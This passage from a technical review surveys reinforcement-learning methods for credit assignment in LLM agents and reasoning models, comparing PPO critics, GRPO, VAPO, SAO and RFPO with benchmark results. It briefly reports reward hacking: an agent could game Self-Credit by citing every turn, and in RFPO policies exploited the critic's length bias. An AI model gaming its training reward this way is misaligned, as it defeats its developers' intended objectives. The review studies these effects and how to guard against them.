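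Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the policy itself to assign credit to turns, without training a scorer. After a successful attempt, they add the outcome to the prompt and measure the probability the policy now assigns to each action it took. Actions that are more probable in hindsight get more credit, which is added to the usual GRPO advantage.

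In theory, this is another route to the value function. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, success) / P(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

In the two-method example, the policy chooses method A in half of all attempts but in 80% of successful ones. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which matches Q / V. Tan and colleagues instead divide an action's hindsight probability by the average over all actions in the attempt, so a routine action may score well just because it is easy to predict. Zhang classes such ratios as proxies for credit unless researchers check them against real continuations or interventions.

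The method still outperformed GRPO in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. The success rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Spreading credit across neighboring actions raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9%.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) has the agent identify its own important turns. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary that cites the earlier turns with the most useful evidence, and cited turns can get extra credit. An agent could game this by citing everything, so the method compares attempts at the same question. A turn gets the largest boost if at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn and no failed attempt does. If failed attempts cite it too, the boost disappears. Turns that only failed attempts cite can get a larger penalty.

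On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, Self-Credit beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set had only 83 questions, so these leads are about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two sets of research tasks on the open web.

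## Training value models for long tasks

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that it is hard to predict success from an unfinished attempt when only the final outcome earns a reward, especially for reasoning models. As their answers get longer, these models reflect and revise more often, so they may contradict what they wrote earlier. Patel's objection to Sutskever drew on this argument.

Revision also shrinks the differences a critic has to detect. The arithmetic error in the earlier example lowered the value by only 0.04, so a critic typically off by 0.05 would often miss it.

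DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model that activates 2.4 billion parameters per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but almost as well with λ = 1. DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was more practical because PPO needed λ to be tuned and used extra memory and computation for the critic.

In this test, bootstrapping made results worse, and a critic used only as a baseline did no better than a group average. Outcomes may be too hard to predict from partial answers. Another possible reason is that standard PPO trains its critic badly, and there is good evidence that it does.

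### Bad starting points and fading rewards

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. With standard PPO, the model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced the collapse to the critic's starting point. As with InstructGPT, the critic began as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only complete answers. It gave low scores to the early parts of an answer because they were incomplete, and higher scores as the answer went on. GAE treats each rise as credit for the tokens before it, so early tokens got the most undeserved credit and training favored them over later ones. Value pretraining corrects this by freezing the policy, letting it write answers, and training the critic on their final rewards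 before PPO begins.

The other problem is that PPO often uses GAE to compute the critic's training targets too. At λ = 0.95, the final reward's weight in the target for a token 100 tokens earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so early in a long answer the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues therefore used λ = 1 for the critic, making its target the actual final reward, and kept a lower λ for the policy.

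With both repairs and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 41.9% on AIME, compared with 5.6% for standard PPO and 35.8% for GRPO. With twice the limit, it scored 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO.

Some bootstrapping by the policy helped in these experiments. With the critic's λ at 1, the score was 41.3% when the policy's λ was 0.95 and 29.4% when it was also 1. DeepSeek's result seems to contradict this, but its runs used ordinary PPO, which has one λ for both the critic and the policy. The runs at 0.95 may have suffered because the critic learned from weakened rewards, not because the policy bootstrapped.

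A fixed λ of 0.95 spreads credit over roughly 20 tokens, however long the answer is. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the policy's λ depend on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

Credit then reaches back over about αl tokens, a fixed share α of the answer's length l. With the paper's setting of α = 0.05, that is 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer (λ = 0.98) and 500 in a 10,000-token answer (λ = 0.998).

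The method scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO, the GRPO variant, on the same base model. Without value pretraining it scored 11%, without separate λs 33%, and without the length adjustment 45%. Part of the lead over DAPO came from training the policy to imitate its own correct answers, which is separate from the critic. Without this training, the method scored 54%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, offer another explanation for PPO's instability. Their runs failed when they updated the policy several times on each batch, and became stable when they updated it only once. But they also trained the critic alone for the first 30 steps, so their result doesn't show that value pretraining is unnecessary.

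### What a critic can predict

Better training may not be enough. A standard critic reads the prompt and partial answer and estimates the value in a single pass through the network, without reasoning step by step. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this is too little computation, because the value depends on how the rest of a long chain of reasoning will turn out.

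Part of their case is theoretical. For some tasks, computing the value is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and researchers widely believe that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve all such problems in one pass. This is a worst-case result, so we can't conclude from it whether ordinary mathematics problems are too hard for a standard critic.

Their experiment is more informative. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its chance of success, with ten runs at each size. The larger critics had about the same errors as the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between runs. They also trained critics that write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These critics had lower errors at every size, improved with size, and varied less between runs. Both kinds were tested the same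 way, so noise in the test can't explain why the standard critics didn't improve with size.

A capable model isn't automatically a good critic, because the value depends on what a particular policy will do next. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129 when given the policy's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's results had an error of 0.051.

The effect on the policy was modest. Average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks was 51.9% with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with a standard critic and ByteDance's repairs, and 50.2% with GRPO. The reasoning critic overtook the other methods in fewer training steps, but each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. The near tie between the repaired standard critic and GRPO suggests that ByteDance's ten-point lead over GRPO depends on the set-up.

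Values are also harder to estimate far from the outcome. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested PPO's critic on ALFWorld and WebShop. They sampled several actions from the same point in a task, estimated each action's value from repeated continuations, as VinePPO does, and checked how often the critic ranked pairs of actions correctly. The critic's accuracy fell as the end of the task got further away, and it was close to chance for the most distant third of decisions.

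Some of this decline may be measurement error. If two early actions have nearly the same value, a ranking based on a limited number of continuations can easily be wrong. But early choices of approach are what Sutskever wanted a value function to judge. Liu and colleagues added a separate prediction of task success and gave it more weight when it had been accurate, which improved success rates by up to 4.1 points.

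### Critics return for agents

Some developers have gone back to critics for training agents, partly because the groups of attempts that GRPO needs are inconvenient to collect. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that agents' attempts vary greatly in length. Developers can avoid leaving hardware idle by updating the policy as attempts arrive. But GRPO can't use an attempt until the slowest one in its group has finished, and by then the policy may have changed several times. An agent that learns from real users may also get only one attempt at each request, so GRPO has nothing to compare it with.

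The SAO method uses one rollout per prompt and a critic in place of the group average. It pretrains the critic on a large set of attempts, then updates it twice for every policy update so that the critic keeps up with the policy. It freezes the critic's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because training them was unstable. When SAO computes advantages, it skips text that the agent did not write, such as tool output.

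On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, SAO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%. GRPO with the same improvements to its policy update reached 27.0%. SAO also led by about four points on each of four mathematical benchmarks.

These results depended on training the critic well. SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025. With one critic update instead of two it scored 95.0%, and without frozen attention it scored 90.6%. Replacing the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards lowered the score to 79.8%.

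The Chinese company Z.ai used SAO in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, which shows that training with a critic is practical at a large scale. Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO only on the smaller model, so their results don't establish that SAO beats GRPO at the larger scale.

### When a critic is worth its cost

SAO used 128 rollouts per update, and *VAPO* used 512. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that comparing methods at one batch size can't establish which is better. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task.

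One proposed explanation builds on the trade-off between noise and the bias from bootstrapping. A larger batch averages out the noise but not the bias, so PPO should do better with small batches, while GRPO should catch up as batches grow.

They measure how well an update agrees with the correct direction by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match. For a batch of B rollouts,

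expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the cosine for the method's average update and ν measures its noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 rollouts, PPO's expected cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000 rollouts, they are 0.80 and 0.95. The two methods are equal at 1,500.

The researchers tested this on simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the correct direction from about two million rollouts. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the formula's predictions were typically within 0.003 of the measured cosines. GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task grew from 5 actions to 200, so longer tasks need larger batches. PPO's average direction was always less accurate than GRPO's. PPO had less noise than GRPO in 66 of 90 comparisons, so even a trained critic doesn't always reduce noise.

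The pattern was similar for the language models. In mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied every version of PPO at batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096.

For longer tasks, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to work in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. They used the length-adjusted λ from *VAPO*, but with less bootstrapping. With α = 1.5, the final reward keeps about half its weight even at the first token of a long attempt, compared with about 14% when α = 0.5. The table gives average scores on two terminal benchmarks after 200 updates. The agent scored 18.0% before training.

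| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

A critic was most useful when there was only enough computation for a small number of rollouts. PPO with 128 rollouts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic that all the PPO runs shared. A developer training only one model would have to add all of those hours, but PPO would still need less than half as much computation as GRPO. At 2,048 rollouts, however, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18% to 29% less computation.

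Too much bootstrapping removed this advantage sooner. In mathematics, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 from 1,024 rollouts onwards, but only matched the versions that used less bootstrapping. This fits the explanation, since more bootstrapping means more bias.

The study used two small language models and trained the agent only once per setting. Repeating the evaluation eight times doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Mathematics and terminal work also differ in many ways besides length, so the later catch-up for agents may have causes other than task length.

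The critics were also given information that the policy lacked: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the hidden tests and target state in agent tasks. This does not necessarily bias training, and a developer with an automatic grader may have the same information. But it makes prediction easier than in Patel and Sutskever's discussion, which was about what a model could learn from the attempt itself. Hiding the answers in mathematics changed average accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The researchers did not run this test for agents.

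### Finer credit or an earlier signal?

Sutskever's proposal combined finer credit with a signal before the attempt ends. SAO and the critics that Wei and colleagues tested mainly provide finer credit. Both learn from the final rewards of completed attempts, and with α = 1.5 the policy's advantages still depend heavily on the final grade. On the control tasks, PPO without bootstrapping did about as well as PPO with α = 1.5. The critic helped there almost entirely by serving as a baseline, which can't replace the final grade.

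Li and colleagues came closer to providing an early signal with RFPO. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and its critic on about 560,000 graded attempts. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy, basing the reward on the critic's estimate at the last available token. An attempt could therefore receive a reward without reaching an answer. To stop the policy from exploiting the critic's bias against long answers, they corrected the estimate for length and converted it to a reward of 0 or 1.

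With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the attempts were unfinished. RFPO's validation accuracy averaged 47.6% during training, compared with 46.6% for PPO with real grades and the same limit. RFPO used 264 GPU-hours instead of 327, not counting the initial training of the critic. The scores were almost equally reliable whether 3% or 27% of attempts were incomplete. In both cases, about 89% of the attempts that received a reward of 1 deserved it.

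The gains from this stage of training were small for both methods. In a separate test with a 5,120-token limit, the policy averaged 40.0% on four benchmarks at the start, 41.1% after RFPO and 41.8% after PPO. RFPO's matching PPO is less impressive because PPO added only 1.8 points.

The researchers also tried using the length-corrected estimate directly as the reward, without converting it to 0 or 1. One run reached 29.2% on AIME 2026, above PPO's best score of 25.0%, but later lost the gain. Every run of this kind eventually declined as the policy exploited the remaining length bias. A reward of 0 or 1 limits this exploitation because raising the estimate further above the threshold doesn't increase the reward.

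RFPO's critic was much less useful early in an attempt. After 1,024 tokens, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same problem only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). From 4,096 tokens onwards, it did so 84% of the time. In a run that cut attempts off at 1,024 tokens and used the uncorrected score as the reward, validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. Sutskever's example also involved a signal after a thousand steps, but the model in it had already concluded that its approach was unpromising, which should make failure easier to predict.
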